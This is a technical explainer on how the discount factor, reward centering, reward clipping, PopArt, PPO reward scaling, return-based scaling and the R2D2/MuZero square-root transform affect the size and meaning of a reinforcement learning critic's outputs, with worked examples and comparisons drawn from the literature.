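# How value rescaling and normalization hide the scale of a critic's outputs

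## What a critic's number means and why the discount sets its size

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. In an Atari game the reward is usually the change in score. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. Many agents also contain a critic, a neural network that predicts how much reward is still to come, and training uses these predictions to improve the policy.

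A critic's output indicates how good or bad a trained agent rates a situation, but the number is easy to misread. Its size depends heavily on the discount factor, a training setting that has nothing to do with how good the situation is. In many recent agents, the designers also trained the critic on rescaled numbers, so the network's last layer does not output the predicted reward directly.

### Return, discount and horizon

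A critic predicts the return, which is the discounted sum of future rewards from a state onward. If the coming rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward delayed by 100 steps is multiplied by about 0.37, and one delayed by 500 steps by less than 0.01. What happens next usually depends partly on chance, so the critic estimates the average return over the possible futures, which is called the value of the state.

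Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, forever. Its value is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, 333 at γ = 0.997 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Raising the discount from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore makes the critic's numbers ten times larger, even though the environment is the same.

The quantity 1/(1−γ) is the horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count toward the return. Rewards beyond the horizon still add to the return, but with less weight. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives a formula for the number of steps needed to come within a chosen error of the full sum. For a reward of 1 per step at γ = 0.99, coming within 1 of the full 100 takes 459 steps. The paper also explains that the value equals the undiscounted total the agent would expect if the task had a chance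 of 1−γ of ending for good at every step. At γ = 0.99, such a task lasts 100 steps on average. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) notes that agents trained with a discount fail to optimize behaviour that plays out over timescales longer than the horizon.

In most tasks, the agent's designer chooses the discount γ, which is not part of the environment. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that the value of a policy, and even which policy counts as best, depends on γ. He adds that researchers train Atari agents with γ below 1 but report the undiscounted score. So even a perfectly accurate critic's output at the start of a game is not a forecast of the final score.

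The agent can't wait for an endless sum to finish, so it trains its critic on a target, a number it can compute now. The target is usually the next reward plus γ times the critic's own estimate for the next state, and using the critic's estimates this way is called bootstrapping. With a reward of 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and a critic that starts at zero, the first target is 1, the next 1.99, then 2.97, and the estimate slowly approaches 100. Each round closes 1% of the remaining gap. At γ = 0.999 each round closes only 0.1%, so getting halfway takes 693 rounds instead of 69. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) describes a game with a large negative reward at every step in which the critic's average value can take 500 million frames to become accurate.

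### The offset and the centred value

A constant reward is a special case, but something close to it hides inside the values of any task that goes on indefinitely. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, build on a result that David Blackwell published in 1962, the Laurent-series decomposition of the value:

value of a state = average reward/(1−γ) + differential value of the state + error

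A state's value is the sum of an offset, a differential value and an error. The offset is the same for all states and equals the average reward, which is the policy's long-run reward per step, divided by 1−γ. The differential value is the reward above the average that the agent collects by starting from this state instead of a typical one, and it does not depend on γ. The error depends on γ and vanishes as γ approaches 1. The centred value is the value minus the offset, so it equals the differential value plus the error.

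The offset equals the average value exactly at any discount, not only near γ = 1, when each state is weighted by how often the policy visits it in the long run. Every value is an expected next reward plus γ times an expected next value, and under this weighting the next state has the same distribution as the current one. The average value V therefore satisfies V = average reward + γV, which gives V = average reward/(1−γ). Dewanto and Gallagher warn that the equality is only approximate when the states come from another source, such as the opening moments of an episode. A trained critic can be checked by averaging its values over the states the agent visits and multiplying by 1−γ, which should give a result close to the reward per step.

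The decomposition needs a continuing task, one that never ends. Naik and colleagues state it for ergodic tasks, in which the policy keeps returning to every state, but Dewanto and Gallagher require only a single set of states that the agent revisits forever, possibly with others that it passes through and leaves. If a task can instead trap the agent in one of two separate regions, each region has its own average reward, so no single offset applies to all states.

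Naik and colleagues show the effect with a loop of three states. The agent goes from A to B to C and back to A. It earns 3 on the step from A to B and nothing on the other two, so the average reward is 1. Starting from A, the rewards are 3, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 and so on, so the value of A is 3/(1−γ³). C is one step before A and B is two steps before it, so their values are γ and γ² times that of A.

| γ | Offset | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | A centred | B centred | C centred |
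|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 | 1.15 | −1.07 | −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 9.96 | 1.07 | −1.03 | −0.04 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 101.01 | 99.00 | 100.00 | 1.01 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,001.00 | 999.00 | 1,000.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |

The values grow more than a hundredfold down the table while the centred values hardly move. They settle at the differential values 1, −1 and 0. (A strict loop like this one needs a small technical repair. The running total of reward above the average, starting from A, goes 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 and never converges, so one takes its mean, which is 1. Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning Near-Blackwell-Optimal Policies for Real-World Applications*, notes that periodic tasks call for averaged limits of this kind.)

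Only the centred values distinguish A from B. The gap between the best and worst states is about a fifth of the typical value at γ = 0.9, but only a five-hundredth at γ = 0.999. An observer who sees a critic output 1,001 and then 999 might well conclude that nothing happened, even though the agent has moved from the best state to the worst. The gap between two actions can be smaller still. Schneckenreither works through a small task at γ = 0.99 in which two actions have values of 100.502 and 100.482. He calls such values hard to interpret and adds that a learner with any approximation error can easily pick the wrong action.

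The offset also depends on where the reward's zero point is set. Adding a constant c to every reward in a continuing task raises every value by c/(1−γ) but doesn't change the centred values or the ranking of policies by average reward. An output can therefore be large and positive simply because the designer gives the agent a bonus for each step it stays upright.

### Tasks that end

None of this carries over directly to episodic tasks, such as a game that ends when the player runs out of lives. Naik and colleagues regard the long-run average reward as undefined in such tasks. Dewanto and Gallagher, like many researchers, treat the end of an episode as a final state that gives zero reward forever, so the average reward and the offset are 0 for every policy. Either way, there is no shared constant to subtract, and the whole value depends on the state.

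In an episodic task, a higher discount still raises the critic's values, but the number of steps left limits the increase. With a reward of 1 per step and 50 steps left, the value is 39.5 at γ = 0.99 and 48.8 at γ = 0.999. With 10,000 steps left, the values are about 100 and 1,000, the same tenfold difference as in a continuing task. A long episode therefore resembles a continuing task for most of its length, until the end comes within the horizon.

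Subtracting a constant from the rewards can also ruin an episodic task. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid in which the agent gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest path. Subtracting the average reward of −1 makes the reward for every step 0, and wandering forever becomes as good as going straight to the goal.

### What happens when training removes the offset

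In continuing tasks, an agent can keep a running estimate of its average reward and subtract it from each reward before computing the target. Experiments on this method, called reward centering, are the best evidence that the offset makes a critic's values harder to learn as well as harder to interpret.

Naik and colleagues tested centering with Q-learning, a method whose critic predicts the return from a state and an action. In their main task the agent manages a queue, accepting or rejecting jobs that pay 1, 2, 4 or 8. They recorded the size of the learned values late in training. Without centering it was 26.57 at γ = 0.9, 267.91 at γ = 0.99 and 1,434.47 at γ = 0.999. With centering it never exceeded 0.51. Multiplying the uncentered values by 1−γ gives rewards per step of 2.66, 2.68 and 1.43, so the third is little more than half of the other two. Q-learning without centering also performed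 worse at discounts this close to 1, which may account for some of the shortfall, but the critic's values were probably still rising when training stopped. At a long horizon, a critic's output may therefore reflect how long it trained as much as what the state is worth.

A centred critic can still have an offset. If the estimate of the average reward is wrong by k, every value is shifted by a constant k/(1−γ), so an error of 0.01 shifts every value by 10 at γ = 0.999. A plain running average of the rewards gives a wrong estimate when the agent learns about one policy from data that another policy collected. Naik and colleagues therefore prefer to update the estimate from the critic's prediction errors.

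*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) shows that even this version removes most of the offset but not all of it. By the paper's formula, the offset in the three-state loop would fall from 100 to about 3.2 when γ = 0.99 and the constant that sets the relative speed of the two updates is 0.1.

Their main contribution is the breadth of their experiments, which ran four standard algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) on 15 simulated robot tasks. They measured each result as a margin over a policy that acts at random. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 usually hurt. On Humanoid, a walking robot that the simulator resets when it is about to fall, the margin fell by between 42% and 75%. The largest exception was a swimming robot, on which TD3 and SAC gained roughly 700%. Adding 100 to every reward did more damage. At γ = 0.99 that raises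 every value by 10,000 without changing which behaviour is best, yet on HalfCheetah, a running robot, the algorithms lost between 55% and 96% of their margin.

With centering, the same shift on HalfCheetah changed the results by less than 5%, and the loss on Humanoid at the higher discount fell to between 3% and 13%. Wan and colleagues report that SAC improved by 158% on average over the 15 tasks, but nearly all of that comes from the swimming robot, where SAC had barely learned anything before. Without that task, the average is about 7%. They also qualify the earlier finding that centered agents do well all the way up to γ = 1. On their larger tasks a high discount still did some harm, and on a few tasks without resets centering hardly reduced the harm.

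*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (Farrahi and Mahmood, 2025) later gave limited support to the same conclusion. It found that a version of SAC that subtracts a running average reward was less sensitive to discounts near 1 than the ordinary episodic version. But the experiment also changed how the algorithm handles falls and, on several tasks, the rewards themselves, so the lower sensitivity can't be attributed to subtracting the average alone.

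### Why designers rescale, and what clipping did

Centering subtracts a constant but doesn't rescale what remains, which can differ widely in size from task to task. The highest possible scores in Atari games range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). This range makes it hard for one agent to learn all of these games with one set of training settings, because the size of the targets affects the size of the training updates.

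van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, work out how. A critic's last layer multiplies a set of internal features by weights and adds up the results. If the targets double, the prediction errors double, and so in time do the last layer's weights, since the outputs have to be twice as large. The update that reaches the layers below is proportional to the errors times those weights. It therefore quadruples, and van Hasselt and colleagues see no good reason why it should. They measured the size of the gradients, the signals that drive these updates, for an agent trained on the true rewards of 57 Atari games. The typical size varied by more than six orders of magnitude between games. A step size small enough for one game would leave the agent learning next to nothing on another.

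DQN, the deep Q-network that DeepMind's researchers first used to learn Atari games from screen images, applied a crude early remedy by replacing every positive reward in training with 1 and every negative reward with −1. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) explains that this limits the size of the gradients and allows the same learning rate to be used for several games. It also acknowledges that the agent can no longer tell a large reward from a small one.

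This practice, known as clipping, changes the agent's objective from scoring the most points to scoring as often as possible. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet is worth 25, but under clipping each counts as 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues observed that the clipped agent did not favor ghosts over pellets. *Return-based Scaling* lists Bowling and Skiing as games that are impossible to solve with clipped rewards. But clipping works in some other games. In Time Pilot, an agent trained on the true rewards learned to go straight for the valuable mothership, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run.

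Clipping rewards also doesn't change how much the discount can scale up values. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values can still range from −100 to 100. A return is always in the units of the reward the agent was trained on, so if a critic trained on clipped rewards outputs 20, that is a discounted count of scoring events (minus any penalties), not points. No later step can convert it to points, because the network doesn't record how many points those events were worth.

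### Raw output and readout

Later schemes rescale the critic's target instead of the reward. This keeps the objective the same or nearly the same, but it splits the critic's prediction into two quantities. The first is the raw output, which the network's last layer emits. The second is the value in return units, which the readout computes from the raw output. Van Hasselt and colleagues write the raw output as a normalized function g and the value as an unnormalized function f = σg + μ, where σ and μ are a stored scale and shift. A raw output of 1.2 might stand for a return of 11 or 101, depending on σ and μ. In a plain critic the two quantities are equal, which is perhaps why people so easily confuse them.

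The code that converts a critic's raw outputs back into return units is usually easy to find. Bootstrapping adds an observed reward to the critic's estimate of a later state, and the sum makes sense only if both are in the same units. The training code therefore has to do this conversion every time it builds a target, and anyone interpreting the critic can use the same conversion to read its outputs.

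Four kinds of scheme are in common use. PopArt (van Hasselt and colleagues) normalizes targets by a running mean and standard deviation and adjusts the last layer so that predictions in return units do not change. R2D2 and MuZero, two game-playing agents from DeepMind, pass their targets through an invertible function that compresses large values roughly to their square root. DreamerV3, an agent that learns from outcomes predicted by a learned model of its environment, uses logarithmic compression and a categorical critic, which outputs probabilities over a fixed set of bins that the readout then averages. Distributional heads also output many numbers, but these describe the full range of possible returns, so the expected return has to be computed from them.

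## PopArt and other normalization by running statistics

PopArt stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". Van Hasselt and colleagues designed it so that DQN could learn from true rewards instead of clipped ones. Anyone who has the stored shift μ and scale σ can easily undo PopArt's normalization by multiplying the normalized output by σ and adding μ.

### The algorithm

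The critic's last layer computes the raw output g = Wh + b, where h stands for the network's internal features of the state, W for a set of weights and b for a constant. The value in return units is again f = σg + μ. For each new target Y, also in return units, the algorithm takes three steps.

1. It updates the statistics. With a small step size β, the new shift is μ_new = (1−β)μ + βY. A second running average, ν, tracks the squared targets in the same way, and the new scale is σ_new = √(ν_new − μ_new²).
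2. It corrects the last layer, setting W_new = (σ/σ_new)W and b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new.
3. It trains the network to bring its raw output closer to the normalized target, (Y − μ_new)/σ_new.

The second step keeps the value of every state unchanged, as two lines of algebra show:

σ_new(W_new h + b_new) + μ_new = (σWh + σb + μ − μ_new) + μ_new

= σ(Wh + b) + μ

Suppose μ is 50, σ is 10 and the raw output for some state is 1.2, so the critic's predicted value is 62. If the statistics change to μ = 80 and σ = 20, the correction changes the raw output to −0.9, and 20 × (−0.9) + 80 is again 62. The raw output has changed sign although the critic's prediction is the same.

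The first step protects the network from sudden large targets. A target far outside the usual range also raises σ before the network trains on it. Substituting the update rules gives

(normalized target)² = (1−β)(Y−μ)² / (σ² + β(Y−μ)²)

which can never exceed (1−β)/β, however large Y is. For β = 0.0001, every normalized target therefore lies within ±100. Van Hasselt and colleagues stress that this bound requires no knowledge of the rewards in advance. It does require the order above, with the statistics updated first, and it fails if the programmer puts an upper limit on σ.

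A raw output of 1 usually means one standard deviation above the average target, but not in every version. An appendix to the van Hasselt paper describes some variants that aim for a different standard deviation. Others set μ midway between a low and a high percentile of the targets, and σ to half the distance between those percentiles. All of them use the same readout, σg + μ.

### The objection that the targets keep moving

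Normalizing by running statistics could make learning harder. If μ and σ keep changing, the normalized target for a state changes even when its return does not. Without a correction, each change in the statistics would also shift the critic's unnormalized values for all states, including those it already had right.

The correction in PopArt's second step moves the raw outputs along with the normalized targets, so the error that drives training is always (f − Y)/σ. The shift μ cancels, and σ only changes the size of the updates.

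Van Hasselt and colleagues tested the correction on a small prediction problem. A network read binary numbers between 0 and 1,023 and had to output their values, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Normalization without the correction learned faster than plain training, but its errors rose after each outlier because the change in statistics disturbed the outputs for the small numbers. PopArt, which includes the correction, did much better. The best β was 0.0001 without the correction and about 0.3 with it, so the correction allowed the statistics to follow the targets about 3,000 times faster.

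*K-Score* (2026) proposes replacing running averages with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy observations. It criticizes methods based on running averages as heuristic. Their behaviour depends on how fast the averages discount old data, and they ignore uncertainty in the estimated mean and standard deviation. This causes trouble when the distribution of rewards changes during training, as it does whenever the agent improves. The criticism partly applies to PopArt, whose correction keeps a poor estimate of σ from corrupting the values directly, but the estimate still sets the size of the next update.

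Van Hasselt and colleagues also proved that, under ordinary gradient descent on squared errors, a PopArt critic is equivalent to one that outputs return units directly and divides the updates to all layers below the last by σ². The two networks have identical internal features and identical values throughout training. Only the units of the last layer differ. The normalized number at the output is therefore a bookkeeping choice, and one shouldn't read anything into its being small. (The proof doesn't cover optimizers such as Adam, which already rescale each weight's update.)

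### Results on Atari

In their main experiment, van Hasselt and colleagues trained Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, on 57 Atari games, once with clipped rewards and once with unclipped rewards and PopArt. Across 95% of the games, typical gradient sizes varied by a factor of almost 10,000 with clipping but at most 100 with PopArt.

After 200 million frames per game, the PopArt agent scored at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player, the median difference was +0.4% and the mean difference was +34%. Despite the near-zero median, scores rose dramatically in Gopher and Centipede and fell substantially in Video Pinball and Star Gunner. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent now hunted ghosts. Van Hasselt and colleagues achieved their goal of removing clipping without losing performance overall.

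An agent trained with PopArt can still be sensitive to the size of the rewards. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested PopArt with A2C, a simple algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together, on a small game called Catch. The agent scored 0.97 with the normal rewards and 0.996 with rewards a thousand times larger, but only 0.005 with rewards a thousand times smaller. One possible cause is the lower limit that many implementations put on σ to avoid dividing by almost zero. If the true spread of the targets is below that limit, the normalized targets stay tiny.

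### What happens to the discount

In a continuing task, subtracting μ removes the offset, and dividing by σ removes the scale of what remains. In the three-state loop from the previous section, if the agent visits the states equally often and the critic is accurate, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the three values.

| γ | μ | σ | Raw output for A | Raw output for B | Raw output for C |
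|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.86 | 1.25 | −1.20 | −0.04 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.82 | 1.23 | −1.22 | 0.00 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.82 | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0.00 |

The values grow a hundredfold from the first row to the last, while the raw outputs are almost identical. Someone who saw only the raw outputs couldn't tell which critic had the longer horizon. All of that information is in μ, and multiplying μ by 1−γ gives the average reward, which is 1 in each row. In a real agent this estimate is rougher, because μ lags behind the current policy and may include targets from old data. An episodic task has no offset to recover, and μ is the average target.

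The loop is a special case because its rewards are not random. σ measures the spread of the targets, and noisy rewards add to that spread without changing any value. Suppose each reward in the loop carries random noise with a standard deviation of 2. At γ = 0.99, with targets built from one reward and the critic's next estimate, σ rises from 0.82 to 2.16, and the raw output for A falls from 1.23 to 0.47. With full returns as targets, σ would be 14.2 and the raw output for A would be 0.07. At γ = 0.999, still with full returns, they would be 44.7 and 0.02.

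The discount can also affect the raw output through σ. With long targets and noisy rewards, σ grows roughly with the square root of the horizon. *Return-based Scaling* gives the same rule, since it estimates that the variance of returns with no structure in time grows in proportion to the horizon. Two critics with the same values can still have very different raw outputs because one bootstraps after one step and the other after twenty.

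PopArt and reward centering both subtract an average, but only centering removes the offset from what the critic has to learn. PopArt's correction is designed to keep every value the same when μ changes, so the critic still has to learn the offset through bootstrapping. Naik and colleagues treat centering as distinct from methods that adapt the scale, and suggest combining the two.

### One critic for many tasks

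*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) applies PopArt to a single agent that learns many games at once. Without normalization, games with large returns dominate the updates to the shared network. Clipping rewards doesn't fully solve this, because a game that gives a reward at every step still has much larger returns than one that gives a reward every few minutes.

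In multi-task PopArt, the critic has one output per task, each with its own μ and σ. Data from a task changes only that task's output and statistics. The tasks share one policy, and the agent isn't told which game it is playing. PopArt also rescales the policy's updates, which depend on the difference between the observed return G and the critic's prediction f. It divides this difference by σ, giving (G − f)/σ, so a difference of one standard deviation has the same effect in every game.

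They added this to IMPALA, a DeepMind agent that gathers experience on many machines in parallel. The scores below are percentages of human performance, with random play at 0%. Atari-57 scores are medians over 57 games, and DmLab-30 scores are means over 30 tasks in a three-dimensional world, with each task's score capped at 100%.

| Benchmark | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Atari-57, clipped rewards | 59.7% | 110.7% |
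| Atari-57, true rewards | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| DmLab-30, training tasks | 60.6% | 73.5% |
| DmLab-30, test tasks | 58.4% | 72.8% |

The second row shows that with true rewards, the ordinary agent learned nothing on at least half of the games, while the PopArt agent did almost as well as with clipping. The separate outputs also give the network extra capacity, so Hessel and colleagues trained a version with separate outputs but no normalization. It did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, so the gain came from the normalization.

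As with clipping, the returns here may not be in game points. On DmLab-30, the agent first passed each reward through a squashing function, so that no gain counted for more than 5 and no penalty for more than 0.3. On Atari, each lost life counted as the end of an episode during training, so the critic predicted rewards only up to the next lost life.

### Reading a saved critic

The values of μ and σ are part of the critic, even though gradient descent doesn't train them, so a checkpoint (a copy of the network saved at some point in training) must include them. If a program loads the weights but leaves μ at 0 and σ at 1, the critic still runs and its outputs look reasonable, but they are not returns. They still rank the states of one task correctly and preserve the ratio between two differences in value, but they lose the values' size, sign and offset.

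You can sometimes recover lost statistics by running the agent, recording its returns, and fitting a straight line that predicts them from the critic's raw outputs. The slope estimates σ and the intercept estimates μ. But if the critic has systematic errors, these estimates will be wrong.

A multi-task critic needs a pair of statistics for each output. Hessel and colleagues found that μ exceeded 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never rose above 15 in Bowling, so a raw output of 0 meant a return of over 2,500 in Crazy Climber and 15 or less in Bowling. Recent agents split the statistics in other ways. *SHRED* (2026), which trains simulated road users by self-play, keeps a pair for each type of road user, and *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps one for each reward component. Single-task agents may also use PopArt, as *V-MPO* (2019) did, so a critic trained on one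 task does not necessarily produce outputs in return units.

The statistics also change during training. In Crazy Climber and Q*bert, μ and σ changed by several orders of magnitude as the agent improved, and in Q*bert they also fell when its performance fell. The same raw output at two checkpoints can therefore represent returns that differ a hundredfold, so converting a checkpoint's outputs to returns requires the μ and σ from that point in training. A graph of the average raw output over training reveals almost nothing about the agent's improvement, because μ rises with the returns and keeps the average close to zero.

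### Reward scaling in PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm for training policies, often comes with another kind of running normalization, which many papers mention only in an appendix. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, list it among nine details that the standard code contained but the original description of the algorithm largely left out. The code keeps a running discounted sum of past rewards,

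R_t = γR_(t−1) + r_t

and divides each new reward by the standard deviation S of all the sums so far. It doesn't subtract a mean. Usually it then clips the result to ±5 or ±10.

Changing the discount normally changes only how the agent adds up its rewards. Here it also changes the rewards themselves, because S depends on γ. The documentation of an older version of Gymnasium, a standard library of reinforcement learning environments, gives the variance of the scaled rewards' moving average as (1−γ)². This is because the average is 1−γ times the discounted sum, and the scaling sets the variance of that sum to 1.

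The effect of reward scaling on the critic's output depends on the noise. In the three-state loop without noise, S is 0.86 at γ = 0.9 and 0.82 at γ = 0.99. The critic's value for A rises from about 12.9 to 123, so the full tenfold increase is still visible. With the same noise as before, S is 14.2 at γ = 0.99 and 44.7 at γ = 0.999, and the critic's values for A are 7.1 and 22.4. The true values differ tenfold, but the critic's outputs differ only about threefold. Reward scaling can therefore hide part of the discount's effect, while PopArt's μ removes the entire offset from the raw output.

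The statistic S is stored outside the network. In Stable-Baselines3, a popular collection of reinforcement learning algorithms, it belongs to VecNormalize, a wrapper that sits between the environment and the agent. The wrapper's own save function writes the running statistics to a separate file. Someone who downloads only the trained network has a critic whose outputs are in units of reward divided by an unknown number.

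The wrapper also takes its own γ, which is 0.99 by default. Anyone interpreting the critic has to look up both this value and the agent's discount, because the wrapper doesn't check that they match. An agent trained at γ = 0.999 may have learned from rewards scaled with γ = 0.99.

If S has been stable for long enough and clipping was rare, multiplying the critic's output by S gives a value in the original reward units, but neither condition is guaranteed. Stable-Baselines3 includes a function that multiplies a scaled reward by S, but it can't restore what clipping removed. This scheme also has no counterpart to PopArt's correction, so when S changes, all the critic's values are wrong by the same factor until it relearns them. According to Gymnasium's current documentation, the scaling will be incorrect if the wrapper is new or the policy has recently changed. Earlier releases also computed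 the discounted sum incorrectly, so the scaling can depend on the library version. According to a comment in the code, using the discounted sum "makes no sense" and is kept only for backward compatibility.

There is good evidence that scaling the rewards helps PPO, but much less evidence that the running statistic is needed. Engstrom and colleagues trained two simulated robots with all 16 combinations of four of the details and found that reward scaling was one of three that were necessary for the best results. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020), scaling more than doubled the average reward on three simulated robots, but dividing by a fixed constant, which would be far easier to undo, worked just as well. Normalizing the critic's targets instead of the rewards gave mixed results in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). It was crucial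 on two robots, slightly helpful on two others and harmful on a fifth.

Research on how agents work internally also uses reward scaling. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) studies the memory that recurrent policies carry from one step to the next. Its PPO agents learned from costs divided by a running standard deviation and clipped to ±10, so their critics predict scaled costs rather than the costs that define the task.

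### Return-based scaling

*Return-based Scaling* proposes a method that normalizes training without changing the units of the critic's output. It divides the prediction error, instead of the target or the reward. The error is the TD error (short for temporal difference), the target minus the current value:

δ = R + γV′ − V

Here V′ is the value of the next state. The agent trains on δ/σ, where

σ² = V[R] + V[γ]E[G²]

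V[R] is the variance of the rewards, E[G²] is the average squared return, and V[γ] is the variance of the discount. The discount varies because the method counts it as 0 on the last step of each episode, when there is no next state. If episodes last T steps on average and γ is close to 1, V[γ] is about 1/T.

The formula approximates the size of the TD errors early in training. The derivation splits the error into three parts (the reward, the change in value from one state to the next, and a small remainder), treats them as independent, replaces the unknown values with observed returns, and then drops small terms. The independence assumptions are rough, but the formula only needs to give the right order of magnitude.

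The discount affects σ through E[G²]. With a reward of 1 at every step and episodes of 1,000 steps, σ is about 2.9 at γ = 0.99 and 13 at γ = 0.999. In a continuing task V[γ] is zero, so σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and doesn't depend on the discount. In both kinds of task, σ affects only the size of the updates. The last layer outputs values in return units, including the offset, so an interpreter doesn't need to rescale or shift them.

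The experiments used R2D2 without its usual target transform on 57 Atari games, with a billion frames and one run per game. Return-based scaling made no meaningful difference with a single critic output at γ = 0.997, probably because the Adam optimizer already evens out the size of the updates.

A second agent had ten value heads, which were separate final layers on a shared network. They covered five discounts (0, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 1), each with both clipped and true rewards. Before every episode, the agent chose which head to follow, favouring those that had led to high scores. Without scaling, the training losses typically differed about a hundredfold between discounts, and even more between clipped and true rewards. A few heads therefore dominated the training of the shared network, and the agent did no better than the one with a single output. Scaling balanced the losses, every head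 predicted returns more accurately, and the scores rose sharply. Accuracy improved most at low discounts, where the unscaled losses had been smallest.

PopArt, applied to each head separately, did almost as well on most measures in this setting but had a much lower median score. It was also unstable in Asterix, where the six-digit score counter resets at a million, which gives the agent a reward of −1,000,000. *Return-based Scaling* attributes PopArt's repeated collapses in this game to statistics that adapt too quickly to recent data, whereas its own σ uses all the data the agent has seen.

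That explanation is plausible, but the comparison wasn't entirely fair to PopArt. Its settings were untuned and capped σ at 1,000. With that cap, the bound on normalized targets no longer holds, and a penalty of a million still normalizes to roughly −1,000. Without the cap, the bound would have been about 32 for the β of 0.001 used there.

Dividing errors by σ does not help the critic learn a large offset faster. To address this, *Return-based Scaling* suggests setting the constant in the critic's last layer to the average return before training starts. In preliminary runs on Skiing, where every step brings a large penalty, the agent with this change passed human level within 2 billion frames, while Agent57, an earlier DeepMind agent, needed 78 billion. The critic's outputs are still ordinary values in return units, but early in training they are close to the average return in every state,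 before the critic has learned how the states differ.

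## The invertible square-root transform in R2D2 and MuZero

PopArt and reward scaling both rely on statistics that change during training. R2D2 and MuZero instead train the critic to predict h(return), where h is a fixed function. Anyone who knows h can invert it at any checkpoint without a stored mean or standard deviation.

*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) introduced the function for Ape-X DQfD, a DeepMind agent that learns Atari games partly from human demonstrations. Targets that vary too much can make a deep Q-network diverge, so Ape-X DQfD shrinks the critic's predictions instead of clipping the rewards.

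R2D2 (Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN) adopted the same function. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues report in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on 57 Atari games. MuZero and Agent57 then took the function from R2D2.

### The function and its inverse

The function, often called the h-transform, is

h(x) = sign(x)(√(|x|+1) − 1) + εx

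where sign(x) is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, and ε is a small constant. Pohlen and colleagues set ε to 0.01, while R2D2, MuZero and Agent57 use 0.001.

| Return | Raw output, ε = 0.001 | Raw output, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 2.33 | 2.42 |
| 100 | 9.15 | 10.05 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 40.6 |
| 10,000 | 109 | 199 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,999 | 10,999 |

Returns much smaller than 1 are roughly halved. Larger ones shrink to about their square root, until the εx term becomes significant. The square-root and εx terms are about equal at a return of 1/ε², which is 10,000 for ε = 0.01 and a million for ε = 0.001. Far beyond that point, a tenfold larger return again gives a nearly tenfold larger raw output.

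Because h(0) = 0 and the function always increases, raw outputs keep the sign and the order of the returns.

To invert h for a positive return x, let u = √(x+1), so that x = u² − 1. The equation h(x) = y then becomes εu² + u − (y + 1 + ε) = 0, an ordinary quadratic in u. Solving it and squaring the result gives

h⁻¹(y) = sign(y)[((√(1 + 4ε(|y| + 1 + ε)) − 1)/(2ε))² − 1]

The term εx keeps the inverse from multiplying an error in the raw output by more than 1/ε. The slope of h at x is 1/(2√(|x|+1)) + ε. Without ε, the slope would approach zero for large returns, and the inverse would magnify small errors without limit. For ε = 0.001, an error of 0.1 in the raw output becomes an error of about 2 at a return of 100, 6 at 1,000 and 17 at 10,000.

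Decoding a critic's output requires the ε used in training, and the default varies between libraries. It is 0.001 in PyTorch's *signed_hyperbolic* but 0.01 in DI-engine's *ding.rl_utils.value_rescale*. If an agent was trained with 0.001, a raw output of 31.6 represents a return of 1,000, but inverting it with 0.01 gives only 671. PyTorch's documentation for the inverse function, *signed_parabolic*, specifies the same ε as in the forward call.

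Two of the best-known papers also misprint the formulas. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the paper that introduced MuZero, put εx inside the bracket:

sign(x)(√(|x|+1) − 1 + εx)

This makes no difference for positive returns, but it reverses the sign of the last term for negative ones. A return of −30,000 would become −142 instead of −202. As returns fell below about −250,000, the function's output would start to rise again, so the function would have no inverse. This is almost certainly a slip, since the paper cites Pohlen and colleagues for the transform.

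The other misprint is in *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), which omits the square from the formula for the inverse. Under that formula, a raw output of 31.6 would decode to 30.6 instead of 1,000.
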